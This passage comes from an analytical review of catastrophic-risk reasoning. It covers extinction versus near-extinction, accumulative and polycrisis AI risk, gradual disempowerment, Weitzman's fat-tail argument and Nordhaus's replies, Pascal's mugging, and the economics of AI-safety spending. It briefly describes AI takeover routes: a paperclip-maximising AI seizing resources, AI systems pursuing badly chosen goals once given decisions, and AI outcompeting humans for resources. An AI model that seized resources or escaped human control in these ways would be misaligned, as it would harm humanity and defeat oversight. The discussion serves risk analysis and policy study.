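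The great bubonic plagues killed 25% to 50% of the people in affected regions, yet civilisation there recovered. The fossil record contains one confirmed case of disease wiping out a mammal species, a rat on remote Christmas Island. Public health measures in and around Wuhan may have cut COVID-19 cases 67-fold by the end of February 2020. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed 9,000 scientists, but a leading expert whom Thorstad quotes doubts that any weapon it produced would have changed the outcome of a battle. A thousand-page study of risky virus research, written for the US government, modelled at most 80 million deaths and didn't mention existential risk.

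This evidence is strongest for natural disease, which Ord himself gives only a 1-in-10,000 chance. It is weaker for engineered disease because, as one reader objected, the biology of 2085 may allow things that were impossible in 2023. Thorstad shows that Ord gave too little support for his estimate of 1 in 30, but doesn't establish the right figure. Thorstad's argument also doesn't make the lesser disaster less worrying. Eighty million deaths is about 1% of humanity, and 800 times the threshold in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of biological risk.

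In the 2022 tournament, the median forecasts of superforecasters and biorisk experts differed a hundredfold on the chance that engineered pathogens would cause extinction. Most of that gap comes from the chance that a catastrophe, if it happened, would kill everyone. Dividing each group's forecast for extinction by its forecast for catastrophe implies that this chance is about one in 80 for the superforecasters and one in three for the biorisk experts, a difference of about 27-fold.

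Dividing medians is a rough method, and there is some reason to doubt the experts' answers. According to *We don’t know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics*, the tournament's experts included 12 graduate students with backgrounds in synthetic biology. Their final estimates were 0.8% for a catastrophic engineered pandemic and 1% for extinction from an engineered pathogen, which is inconsistent because any such extinction would also be a catastrophe.

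*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives median forecasts for all causes together of 20% for catastrophe and 6% for extinction among experts, and 9% and 1% among superforecasters. The superforecasters therefore thought that roughly one in nine catastrophes would end in extinction, a much higher share than for engineered disease alone. This difference fits Thorstad's view that pandemics are especially likely to leave survivors.

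### How much worse extinction would be

Thorstad, in *High Risk, Low Reward*, recalls the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison between a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. After the first, survivors could rebuild civilisation and probably would. Parfit thought the difference between these two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the second would also prevent all future generations from living. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) adds that human history and heritage would be lost in an extinction.

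Let q be the chance that the disaster goes on to kill the remaining 1%, and let F be the number of future people, in billions, who would then never live. With eight billion people alive now, the expected number of lives lost, in billions, is

7.92 + q(0.08 + F).

The table uses the two values of q from the tournament, but only as illustrations, since the forecasters weren't asked about a disaster that kills 99%.

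| Future lives counted | Lives lost if q is 1 in 80 | Lives lost if q is 1 in 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9 billion | 7.9 billion |
| 10 billion | 8.0 billion | 11.3 billion |
| 800 billion | 17.9 billion | 275 billion |

Someone who counts only people alive today has almost no reason to care about q. For them, the critics in Breakthrough Journal are right that extinction is the wrong standard for AI safety, because a nuclear war with survivors would be nearly as bad. For someone who also counts 800 billion future people, the expected loss differs about 15-fold depending on which side is right about the last step.

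The 800 billion figure assumes that today's population replaces itself every 80 years for 8,000 years. If humanity instead faced a 1% risk of extinction every year, it would last another 100 years on average, which gives the 10 billion in the middle row. People who believe that extinction is likely and will stay likely should therefore expect to save fewer future lives by preventing one disaster. This is one reason Thorstad doubts that reducing the risk has astronomical value. *Extinction risk and longtermism* rejects his broader argument. The longer future also becomes plausible again if the danger is temporary.

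The formula also assumes that survivors recover. If they never did, most of the future could be lost even without extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki treat this outcome separately, as irreversible civilisational collapse. RAND's conclusion about nuclear war is less reassuring to someone who thinks recovery is unlikely.

Richards and colleagues compare arguments from extinction to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss outweighs everything else, however improbable it is. The comparison is unfair to anyone who uses finite numbers, as the table does, and a probability of a few per cent. But the bottom row of the table depends mainly on F, which nobody can measure.

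Which controls look worthwhile also depends on F. A refuge that kept a few thousand people alive would save only those people if F is zero. If F is 800 billion and the refuge cut q from 1 in 80 to 1 in 160, it would save an average of about five billion lives per disaster. The value of the measures Vermeer recommends depends less on F, because fewer nuclear weapons, limits on potent greenhouse gases and better pandemic surveillance would also help prevent disasters that leave survivors, whether or not AI causes them.

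Vermeer rejects shutting AI down as a precaution because people care a great deal about its likely benefits. Gardiner's condition for using maximin is that decision makers care little about gains above a guaranteed minimum, and Vermeer thinks AI fails that condition. Under expected value, decision makers have to weigh the benefits against a loss that is about 35 times larger in the bottom right of the table than in the top row. Two people could accept all of RAND's findings and still disagree about a shutdown because only one of them counts future generations.

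## Harms that build up: the gradual route to collapse

RAND's researchers asked whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried. Society might also collapse without such an attempt, if AI caused so many smaller problems that people could no longer recover from a shock they would once have survived. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls the danger of one overwhelming event **decisive risk** and the danger of smaller disruptions that build up **accumulative risk**. A standard example of decisive risk is a superintelligence told to make paperclips that seizes the world's resources to make more of them. Kasirzadeh compares accumulative risk to climate change, where each emission hardly matters but the total does.

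If she is right, disinformation, hacking and job losses are part of the catastrophic risk as well as harms in their own right. She is concerned about different kinds of harm acting together, whereas risk creep across model releases can happen within a single kind of misuse.

### A scenario for 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with an imagined world in 2040, which she calls the "perfect storm MISTER" after the initials of its harms.

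| Harm | The world in 2040 | Effect on the other problems |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Personalised propaganda and fake videos make rational public debate nearly impossible | Divides people, so they struggle to restore order in a crisis |
| Insecurity | Hackers break in through household devices; small laboratories use AI to make deadlier pathogens; people can't tell real records from fakes | Exposes power grids to attack and makes manipulation easier |
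| Surveillance and erosion of trust | Governments watch citizens, citizens resist, and governments watch them more closely | Weakens democratic institutions |
| Economic destabilisation | Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of wealth | Leaves markets fragile and splits the world economy into rival blocs |
| Rights infringement | Privacy breaches and discriminatory profiling are routine | Discourages dissent and deepens inequality |

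The trigger is an AI-driven cyberattack that hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts stop essential services, and already unstable financial markets collapse. Riots follow, and years of disinformation have left people too distrustful to cooperate. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks make worse errors because conditions change so fast. Governments are too busy with crises at home to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

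This trigger is a poor illustration of the theory. Kasirzadeh argues that even a modest disturbance could bring down a sufficiently weakened society, but simultaneous blackouts on three continents would be a disaster for a healthy one too. The scenario therefore doesn't show how much the earlier harms contribute. A shock that people have survived before, such as a regional blackout or a bank failure, would have illustrated the theory better.

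The last step, from collapse to permanent collapse, is also weak. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that today's world is much more tightly connected. Her example is COVID-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can travel quickly, but the world recovered, so it is little evidence that a collapse would be irreversible.

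### How feedback and thresholds work

Feedback occurs when a harm causes further harm of the same kind. For example, disinformation may disrupt society and raise unemployment, and people who feel alienated by losing their jobs may then believe more disinformation. Suppose that each trip round this loop adds r times as much harm as the trip before. One unit of initial harm then grows to a total of

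1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r)

as long as r is less than 1. The total is 5 units if r is 0.8 and 10 units if r is 0.9, so a slightly stronger loop can do as much extra damage as doubling the initial harm. If r is 1 or more, the harm keeps growing until something outside the loop stops it.

A threshold is a point beyond which a small further change has a large effect, in this case the point at which a society can no longer absorb a shock. Suppose a society has 100 units of spare capacity, such as hospital beds, backup power, public money and trust between citizens (the numbers are invented). Five AI-related harms each use 12 units. If the harms interact, each uses one more unit for every other harm present, so two harms use 2 × 13 = 26 units and five use 5 × 16 = 80. That leaves 20 units, too few to absorb a shock that takes 30.

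| Harms present | Capacity left if they don't interact | Capacity left if they interact |
|---|---|---|
| One | 88 | 88 |
| Two | 76 | 74 |
| Three | 64 | 58 |
| Four | 52 | 40 |
| Five | 40 | 20 |

The society survives the shock in every case except the one where all five harms are present and make each other worse. Any one harm alone leaves the society with 88 units, almost three times what it needs to survive the shock. In the case that ends in collapse, removing any one of the five would prevent it. As with marginal risk, the importance of each harm depends on the baseline. A harm that seems trivial in a society with none of the others is decisive in one that already has the other four.

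A sceptic can dispute two of the example's assumptions. If the harms don't interact, the society survives with all five. It also survives if people notice the decline and rebuild 15 units of capacity before the shock.

### Several crises at once

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, gives a more specific reason to expect interaction. A polycrisis is a set of crises that together do more damage than they would separately. He argues that some harms from AI could reduce society's capacity to deal with all the others, in four ways:

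- Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest and weaken governments.
- Responding to frequent attacks and accidents could exhaust money, staff and public patience.
- Rich people who can buy protection from the harms would have less reason to fix them.
- Disinformation could stop people from agreeing on what is wrong.

The second has the clearest precedent. At the peaks of the COVID-19 pandemic, Britain's health system had little spare capacity for anything else. But the pandemic was one large shock, so it doesn't show that several small harms would have the same effect.

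Bales describes routes to catastrophe that don't need a final trigger like the cyberattack in Kasirzadeh's account. In one, a few people or states gain extreme power and keep it. In another, competition leads people to hand most decisions to AI systems that pursue narrow or badly chosen goals. Both could end in a stable society that has permanently lost the chance of a much better future.

His third route is an AI takeover that a healthier society would have stopped, which connects gradual harm to decisive risk. Carlsmith gives a 40% chance that serious damage would lead to permanent loss of power. If a polycrisis raised that to 60%, an invented figure, Carlsmith's overall estimate would rise from about 5% to 7.7%. So someone who thinks mainly about takeover still has reason to care about how well society is functioning.

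### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a process that requires neither a shock nor a weakened society. The paper argues that economies and governments serve people largely because they depend on them. Pay for work has made up about 60% of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, and even dictators need guards who will obey.

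If AI works better and more cheaply than people, companies and states that keep people in charge will lose to those that don't. People could still be rich for a while, through investments or state payments, but their influence would shrink. In the worst case, AI systems would outbid them for land and energy until people couldn't afford to live. National income might grow quickly throughout, so an official who measured only growth or spare hospital beds could conclude that all was well.

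Kulveit and colleagues support the argument with the example of states that live on oil revenue. These governments depend less on taxes, so they can more easily ignore their citizens. The comparison is helpful but not conclusive, since Norway has large oil revenues and remains a democracy. Institutions built while people were still needed may last longer than the theory implies, though Norway's government still depends on human workers and officials.

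This process is easily confused with Kasirzadeh's. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines gradual loss of control in her terms, as small disruptions that weaken society until a critical event, but illustrates it with a scenario of gradual disempowerment, in which AI takes people's jobs and they can no longer afford to survive. The two dangers need different remedies. For example, backup generators help a society survive a blackout but don't help people the economy no longer needs.

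### The missing evidence

These accounts start with harms that people can observe and sometimes price, which answers a complaint that sudden takeover stories jump from today's chatbots to extinction. Bales cites the WannaCry cyberattack, which cost Britain's health service £92 million. The conclusion also doesn't require every harm on the list to happen, so adding harms doesn't make it less likely, as adding premises would.

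Kasirzadeh's route to collapse still requires four claims to be true: the harms make each other worse, they push society past a threshold, people fail to adapt in time, and the damage is permanent. If each claim has a 50% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all four are true is about 6%. She leaves it to later work to set the thresholds and test the model.

Bales says only that the danger is plausible enough to investigate. He deliberately leaves out AI's benefits, such as better cyber defence, and interactions that reduce harm, such as an accident that leads to stricter regulation. This is a sensible way to look for what could go wrong, but it can't show how likely those outcomes are.

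Recent research has measured some of the harms that could build up. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations with chatbots for signs that they could disempower the user. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed this potential, the highest share of any topic. The share was minimal in software development, which made up about 40% of use. Actual disempowerment was less common, though the study probably undercounts it. These figures concern individual users and don't show whether many such conversations weaken an economy or a government.

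Evidence about whole societies is thinner. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, warns that many industries could come to depend on the same few AI models, so that one fault would spread through all of them. A failure in a food system that relied on AI for irrigation and deliveries could spread this way. This is expert judgement about a possible mechanism and doesn't measure how often it happens. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that repeated everyday use of AI deserves as much sustained attention as existential threats, but describes its scenario as illustrative.

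The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current efforts to make society resilient to AI "uneven and largely untested", and finds limited evidence on how the parts of resilience affect one another. Resilience is difficult to measure because, as *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) points out, it is always resilience to a particular threat. Extra hospital beds, for example, don't help restart a power grid. A single figure for spare capacity, like the 100 units above, is therefore a large simplification, and a real society may have many thresholds, or none that anyone could locate.

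### Whether people would adapt

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, describes only feedback that makes things worse. People also organise against technologies that hurt them. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers did the same in the 1830s, and American screenwriters demanded rules on AI in 2023. Countries also differ, and he thinks the European Union's social protections may help it absorb job losses better than the United States can. He considers a smooth worldwide slide into powerlessness unlikely.

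This is a strong objection to any single predicted path, but it is only partly reassuring. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could help governments predict and suppress protest, and that countries that hold back will fall behind those that don't. Jedlička expects resistance to cause conflict, possibly violent, which could be the shock that a weakened society fails to survive. He also warns against survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a danger only by the cases that survived it. Societies have often corrected course, but that doesn't guarantee they could do so when facing systems more intelligent than people.

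### Counting the harms together

Accumulative risk would change which controls are worth their cost. Suppose each harm in the invented society costs $5 billion a year directly, the 30-unit shock has a 2% chance of occurring each year, and collapse costs $10 trillion, the figure used earlier for a million deaths. A control that removes one harm costs $20 billion a year. If that harm is assessed alone, the control loses $15 billion a year. If all five harms are present and interacting, the control also removes a 2% annual chance of losing $10 trillion, which is worth another $200 billion a year.

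A second such control would save only its own $5 billion, because the society could already absorb the shock. Real shocks vary in size, so further reductions would probably help somewhat, but nobody can say by how much without knowing how close the threshold is. If Kasirzadeh is right, reducing ordinary harms reduces catastrophic risk, though the benefit may range from negligible to huge depending on the measure.

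Preventing small harms such as fraud and hacking may do little against gradual disempowerment, since an economy free of both could still stop needing people. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures such as taxing AI revenue and requiring human oversight of important decisions. They admit that such measures sacrifice economic value, give companies a reason to evade them, and work poorly unless most countries adopt them.

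A control on one harm can also worsen another. If the state supports people who have lost their jobs to AI, they rely more on a government that no longer needs them as much. If it polices disinformation, it gains power over what people may say. An agency responsible for only one harm could easily overlook such effects, and a law that counts only single incidents would miss damage that builds up over years.

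Kasirzadeh proposes that regulators in different sectors share data and watch for combined effects, as financial regulators do. But without a test of whether a harm reduces spare capacity, people could defend almost any restriction by claiming that it prevents such a harm. Regulators could start by recording how long hospitals, banks and power companies take to recover from ordinary failures. If spare capacity is shrinking, recovery from failures of similar size should take longer over time.

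## Climate economics: when the worst case dominates the average

A society deciding how much spare capacity to keep has to allow for both ordinary shocks and rare, enormous ones. The enormous ones may add more to its expected losses than all the ordinary ones combined, or almost nothing, depending on how fast the probability falls as the damage grows. Climate economists took up this problem after Martin Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, presented his "dismal theorem", under which the worst cases can outweigh everything else in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

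### Heavy and thin tails

The table gives two invented sets of probabilities for the same four losses.

| Loss | Probability, set A | Expected loss, set A | Probability, set B | Expected loss, set B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 10% | $1 billion | 10% | $1 billion |
| $100 billion | 2% | $2 billion | 0.5% | $0.5 billion |
| $1 trillion | 0.4% | $4 billion | 0.025% | $0.25 billion |
| $10 trillion | 0.08% | $8 billion | 0.00125% | $0.125 billion |

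Each loss is ten times the one above it. In set A the probability falls only fivefold at each step, so the expected loss doubles. In set B it falls twentyfold, so the expected loss halves. An analyst who left out the last row as too unlikely would miss more than half of the total in set A and about 7% of it in set B. A fifth row, for a loss of $100 trillion, would add $16 billion to set A, more than the other four rows together. The total for set A would keep growing for as long as larger losses were possible, but the total for set B would never pass $2 billion.

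Set A has a **heavy tail** (many economists say "fat") and set B a **thin tail**, in the loose sense that matters for adding up losses. Statisticians draw the line elsewhere. Weitzman's *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011) calls a tail thin if its probabilities fall exponentially or faster, as in the normal distribution, and fat if they fall as a power of the loss or more slowly. Both sets have fat tails by that test, because in each a tenfold larger loss always divides the probability by the same number, so set B's tail is fat even though it doesn't dominate the average.

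Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, illustrates the practical difference with building rules near an earthquake fault. Planners might start with earthquakes that have at least a 1% chance each year, and forbid building within 100 metres of the fault. They then add rarer and stronger earthquakes. If the rule hardly changes, they can safely stop adding more. If the required distance keeps growing, to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, there is no best rule.

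### What the data leave open

Most observations come from the middle of a distribution, so they reveal little about whether its tail is fat or thin. Weitzman shows this with climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled and stayed at that level. He fitted a fat-tailed curve and a thin-tailed curve to the same two estimates, a 50% chance of at least 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C.

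| Eventual warming of at least | Fat-tailed curve | Thin-tailed curve |
|---|---|---|
| 3°C | 50% | 50% |
| 4.5°C | 15% | 15% |
| 6°C | 6% | 2% |
| 10°C | 1.4% | 1 in 1.4 million |
| 12°C | 0.8% | 1 in 3 billion |

Someone who knew only the first two rows could defend either curve, yet at 10°C they differ by a factor of about 20,000.

The damage at such temperatures is just as uncertain. In Nordhaus's economic model of climate change, the best known, 10°C of warming would cost 19% of world output. If that happened in 200 years and the economy otherwise grew by 2% a year, the loss would be equivalent to growing by 1.9% a year instead. Weitzman contrasts this with a physiological study in which warming of 11°C to 12°C would leave more than half of today's population living in places where, at least once a year, about six hours outdoors would be fatal. He concedes that Nordhaus never meant the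 formula for such high temperatures. But an analyst who uses it at those temperatures will find that the tail hardly matters, whatever its probability.

### The dismal theorem step by step

Weitzman asks how much consumption people today should give up to guarantee one more unit of it to people about two centuries from now. The answer depends on how poor those future people might be.

An extra dollar is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one. Let C be future consumption as a fraction of today's. In the formula economists normally use, the value of one more unit is

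C^(−η),

where η measures how strongly people dislike risk. A common choice is η = 2. The extra unit is then worth 4 times as much if consumption has halved, 100 times as much if it has fallen to a tenth, and 10,000 times as much if it has fallen to a hundredth. There is no upper limit.

Now let y be the size of the fall in logarithms, so that C = e^(−y). Each increase of 1 in y cuts consumption by 63% and, with η = 2, multiplies the value of an extra unit of consumption by 7.4. If y follows a normal distribution with a known spread, the probability of a very large fall shrinks much faster than this value rises, so the average value is finite.

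In practice people have to estimate the spread. Suppose they are 90% sure that the standard deviation is 1 and think there is a 10% chance that it is 3. The chance of ending up six units below the expected level is about one in a billion if the standard deviation is 1 and 2.3% if it is 3. The overall chance is about 0.23%, which is more than two million times the chance with a standard deviation of 1, and nearly all of it comes from the 10% chance that the standard deviation is 3. *Probing the Improbable* makes the same kind of correction for the chance that an argument is unsound.

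More data reduce the doubt but never remove it, because any finite set of observations could have come from a wider distribution that happened not to produce an extreme result. Weitzman shows that, after averaging over all the spreads the data leave open, the probability of a large fall shrinks only about as fast as

y^(−(n + k)),

where n is the number of observations and k represents the strength of earlier knowledge. The value of an extra unit meanwhile grows as e^(ηy), so the average depends on the product

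e^(ηy) × y^(−(n + k)).

Exponential growth eventually outpaces any power. With η = 2 and n + k = 10, the product shrinks until y is about 5, where consumption is 0.7% of today's, then grows without limit. Doubling n + k to 20 only moves the turning point to about y = 10, where consumption is 0.005% of today's. The average is therefore infinite no matter how much people have learned. Taken literally, this result implies that people today should give up everything for one guaranteed unit of future consumption.

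### Where to put the bound

Weitzman doesn't take the infinity literally and bounds the calculation with a floor on consumption, below which civilisation has ended and things can get no worse. The floor depends on λ, the price people put on the risk of that ending, in multiples of their consumption. For the risk of one's own death, λ is around 100. For civilisation it is presumably higher, and Weitzman tries 1,000. With η = 2, these values put the floor at about 1% and 0.1% of today's consumption. The exact theorem is that, for any fixed n and k, the value of the guaranteed unit grows without limit as λ does.

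His formulas also give the share of consumption that people would pay to remove a catastrophe of probability q completely. With η = 2 it is

qλ / (1 + qλ).

| λ | q = 0.5% | q = 0.05% | q = one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | 4.8% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 33% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 83% | 1% |

Weitzman calculates the 83% figure for q = 0.5%. Only the product of q and λ matters, so a tenfold error in the value of civilisation distorts the answer as much as a tenfold error in the probability.

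These percentages are what people would pay to eliminate the whole risk, which no policy on offer would do, so they are not recommended budgets. Weitzman says that even a willingness to pay close to 100% of consumption would not mean spending 100% on climate change. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), he concludes that fat tails clearly favour stronger cuts in emissions than the standard analysis does, but that how much stronger is unclear. He wants analysts to include losses of 99% of consumption or more in their models, show how far the results depend on assumptions about such extremes, and study emergency measures that could quickly make the tail thinner. Unlike maximin, his approach still weights each outcome by its probability.

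### Nordhaus's objections

William Nordhaus of Yale responded to the theorem within months in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009). He accepted that the choice of probability distribution matters but argued that the theorem's conditions are too limited to cover a wide range of uncertain situations. He explained why in a 2010 paper.

One condition is that the value of an extra unit of consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus imagines an asteroid that people could deflect for $10 trillion. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, they should pay even when the chance of a collision is 10⁻²⁰ or 10^(−1,000,000). No society behaves this way, and it is hard to see why one should.

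The tail must also be heavy enough for the worst case to dominate the average. In Nordhaus's simplified version, the probability of very low consumption follows a power law, and the average is finite as long as η is less than the exponent plus one. He estimated the exponent from falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and also checked a second set of historical disasters. Depending on the sample, his estimates ranged from about 2.3 to 4.5. Even with the lowest estimate, η would have to reach about 3.3 for the average to be infinite, and the usual value is 2.

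This record is a weak guide to a global collapse. Every country in it could trade, borrow or send refugees abroad because the rest of the world was still functioning, and no dataset can include a collapse that left nobody to compile it. Weitzman's version also applies the power law to the logarithm of consumption, which puts far more probability on a near-total loss of consumption.

Nordhaus's most useful point for policy is that the theorem does not include the effect of any policy. An infinite expected loss helps in choosing between two actions only if they change it by different amounts. If no available measure could stop the worst asteroids, they should not affect how much is spent on asteroid defence, however much they add to the expected loss. The break-even rule likewise depends on how much a control would reduce the expected loss.

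The two men also disagreed about the climate evidence. Weitzman had averaged the upper limits from 22 studies to get a 5% chance of very high climate sensitivity. Nordhaus objected that properly combining partly independent studies would give a narrower range. He also used 400,000 years of ice-core data to argue for a ceiling of about 12°C per doubling of carbon dioxide. Weitzman replied that a 2% chance would still disturb him. Even a limit on temperature wouldn't settle the matter for him, because there is no agreed limit on the harm done at 12°C.

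They also differed on whether people could wait, learn and then correct course. Weitzman thought this approach was unreliable because about 35% of the carbon dioxide added to the air remains there after a century, and 20% after a thousand years. With AI, the ability to correct course depends on how a model is released. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall weights that have been published.

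### Life without the infinity

Robert Pindyck, in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, argues that unbounded marginal utility makes little sense. With a bound, the infinite result disappears, and a thin tail can even justify more spending than a fat one. This could happen if most of the harm occurs by 5°C of warming. With greenhouse gases at 800 parts per million, Weitzman's thin-tailed curve gives a 42% chance of at least 5°C, compared with 38% for his fat-tailed curve. At 10°C, the fat-tailed curve gives the higher chance, 4.8% compared with 0.64%.

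Weitzman answers that removing the infinity leaves a large finite number that depends on where the analyst put the bound. The table of payments supports him, since raising λ from 100 to 10,000 increases the payment for a 0.05% risk from 4.8% of consumption to 83%. Bounding each person's utility may not be enough to remove the infinity. The economist Antony Millner shows that some ways of combining individual welfare lead society to treat a catastrophe as infinitely bad even though no individual does. He proposes a different way of combining it that gives catastrophes less weight.

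The views of Nordhaus and Weitzman had moved closer by 2011. In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2011) concluded that tail events need careful analysis and that no universal rule determines when cost-benefit analysis applies. Weitzman wanted people to stop trusting the precision of cost-benefit analysis, but he had never wanted to abandon it.

One of Weitzman's arguments applies more widely than he may have intended. Suppose a policymaker gives a 50% chance to Weitzman's fat-tailed model and 50% to a critic's thin-tailed one. Weitzman says policy should lean towards the fat tail, because wrongly dismissing it would do far more harm, just as a homeowner should not toss a coin when two experts disagree about fire insurance. That is reasonable at 50%, but the same reasoning would favour the fat tail at 1%, or at one in a billion, provided its losses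 were large enough.

### Tiny chances of vast outcomes

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's Mugging*, applies this reasoning to an extreme case. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet, promising to return with something worth much more. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger keeps raising the offer, and eventually claims magical powers that could give Pascal an immense number of extra happy days. If Pascal thinks there is a one-in-a-quadrillion chance that this is true, a promise of ten quadrillion days is worth ten days on average, and he should hand over the wallet.

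Pascal could escape if his belief in the offer shrank faster than the offer grew, so that he considered a reward ten times as large less than a tenth as likely. His expected gains would then behave like set B in the first table. Such doubt is often sensible, since a stranger who promises more is usually less believable. But Pascal would need this pattern to hold for every possible promise, and expected value theory doesn't guarantee that.

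Beckstead and Thomas (2024), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, show that every way of weighing tiny chances of enormous payoffs has unwelcome consequences. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives a 99.9% chance of ten years. He then keeps offering swaps, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 99.9%. Each swap looks good, because the reward grows so much while the chance of getting it barely falls. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket is for 10^50,000 years, but the chance of receiving any of them is less than one in a billion trillion.

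There are three possible responses. A reckless person makes every swap and almost certainly dies that night. A timid person stops at some point, and must then turn down the next reward, however great, to avoid a tiny extra risk. A third person prefers each new ticket to the previous one but prefers the first ticket to the last. That person can pay a little for every swap, including one from the last ticket back to the first, and end up with the original ticket and less money.

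*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) accepts the reckless verdict as the least bad. Wilkinson argues that anyone who rejects it may have to base present choices on remote and irrelevant facts. For example, if extra happy lives count for less once a great many have already existed, then whether to gamble on saving future people could depend on how many people lived happily in ancient Egypt, even though the gamble can't affect them. The drawback of Wilkinson's view is that a large enough promise can always outweigh a certain benefit, such as saving a life today.

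Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, would instead treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. This defeats the mugger, and it matches how people ignore remote dangers every day. But it requires a cut-off, and Weitzman had already objected that cut-offs in climate models are arbitrary. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000. The superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 is well above that, but it works out at about one in 20,000 a year, so a government that applied Buffon's cut-off to each year separately would ignore the risk every year until 2100.

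### A substantial risk and a minute change

Both economists mentioned AI in passing, Nordhaus as "robotic enslavement" and Weitzman as "runaway computer systems", one of half a dozen possible catastrophes he listed. Weitzman felt that climate change was more serious, though he called this little more than raw intuition. He worried less about asteroids because astronomers know how often they hit, and less about genetically modified crops because evolution has already tried countless combinations of genes. Neither reassurance applies to AI, so by his test it belongs nearer to climate change, although a lack of knowledge doesn't prove that the tail is heavy.

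For AI, the bound on losses depends largely on which people are counted. At $10 million a life, the deaths of everyone alive today would cost $80 quadrillion, hundreds of times the world's annual output. Counting 800 billion future people would raise the bound about a hundredfold. At this scale, the break-even rule can also justify spending more than people could pay. Even counting only people alive today, it would value a control that cut the probability of everyone dying by one percentage point at $800 trillion. Weitzman's formula avoids this because the payment can never exceed everything people have.

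Most people who fear an AI catastrophe think it is more likely than the tiny probabilities at issue in Pascal's wager. Their estimates come mainly from personal judgement, and many are 1% or higher. Quiggin (2018), in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, points out that climate scientists call anything from 0% to 5% "extremely unlikely", a range that includes most of the risks people insure against. A critic can dispute the 1% estimate, but can't dismiss a 1% chance as too small to consider.

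A single safeguard may still change the risk very little, even when the danger is substantial. Suppose the probability of extinction from AI is 0.1% a year, or about 1% over a decade. Suppose also that a safeguard affects one of a hundred equally likely routes to disaster and blocks 1% of the cases on that route. It then removes one ten-thousandth of the risk, which lowers the annual probability of extinction by one in ten million.

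That change is worth 800 lives or $8 billion a year under expected value, and nothing under Buffon's cut-off. The expected value is exactly the shortfall that the developer's hypothetical safeguard had to make up. But 10,000 different safeguards like this could together remove the whole 0.1%, and a government that applied the cut-off to each one separately would reject them all. Anyone who wants a cut-off should therefore apply it to the total risk or to a whole programme of controls. The mugger's promise is different, because thousands of similar promises would still leave Pascal with almost no chance of being paid.

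A more practical problem with minute effects is that people may not know their direction. A safeguard might make disaster slightly more likely by driving users to a less careful competitor. If it has a 51% chance of cutting the yearly probability by one in a million and a 49% chance of raising it by the same amount, the expected cut is only one in 50 million. That is a fifth of the cut needed to justify spending $8 billion, even though each possible change is ten times the break-even figure. A government would need good evidence that such a safeguard helps at all before paying for it.

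## How much to spend: an economist's cost-benefit calculation

A government with good evidence that safeguards work must still decide how much to spend on them in total. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, calculated an answer in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). His short version starts from the roughly $10 million that US agencies assign to a statistical life, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than a year of US gross domestic product (GDP) per person, about $85,000. If the danger lies within the next two decades, spreading the $100,000 over those years gives $5,000 a year per person, or between 5% and 6% of GDP.

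Like Weitzman's percentages for climate catastrophe, this is what people would pay to remove the whole risk, not a recommended budget.

### The comparison with Covid-19

Jones uses the pandemic to show that people make sacrifices of this size. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk he puts at around 0.3%, though his count of 1.3 million American deaths in a population of about 330 million implies a risk closer to 0.4%.

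The comparison is suggestive at best. The deaths happened despite the lost activity, so the benefit of the 4% was the deaths avoided, not the deaths that occurred. Jones concedes that the pandemic was short and that there is little sense that 4% was the right amount. Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York was the paper's discussant at the National Bureau of Economic Research. His *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* (slides misdated 2023) adds that Covid had clear victims and well-defined costs, while it is less clear what investing against AI risk would involve. He suggests another comparison, climate change, on which the United States spends about 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP.

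### How the model works

Jones models the population as one typical person facing a dangerous period, which lasts ten years in the baseline. Each year this person spends a share s of income on reducing the risk and consumes the rest. At the end of the period, either AI kills everyone or the danger passes. Jones takes AI's development as given and counts only the remaining life of people already alive as a benefit.

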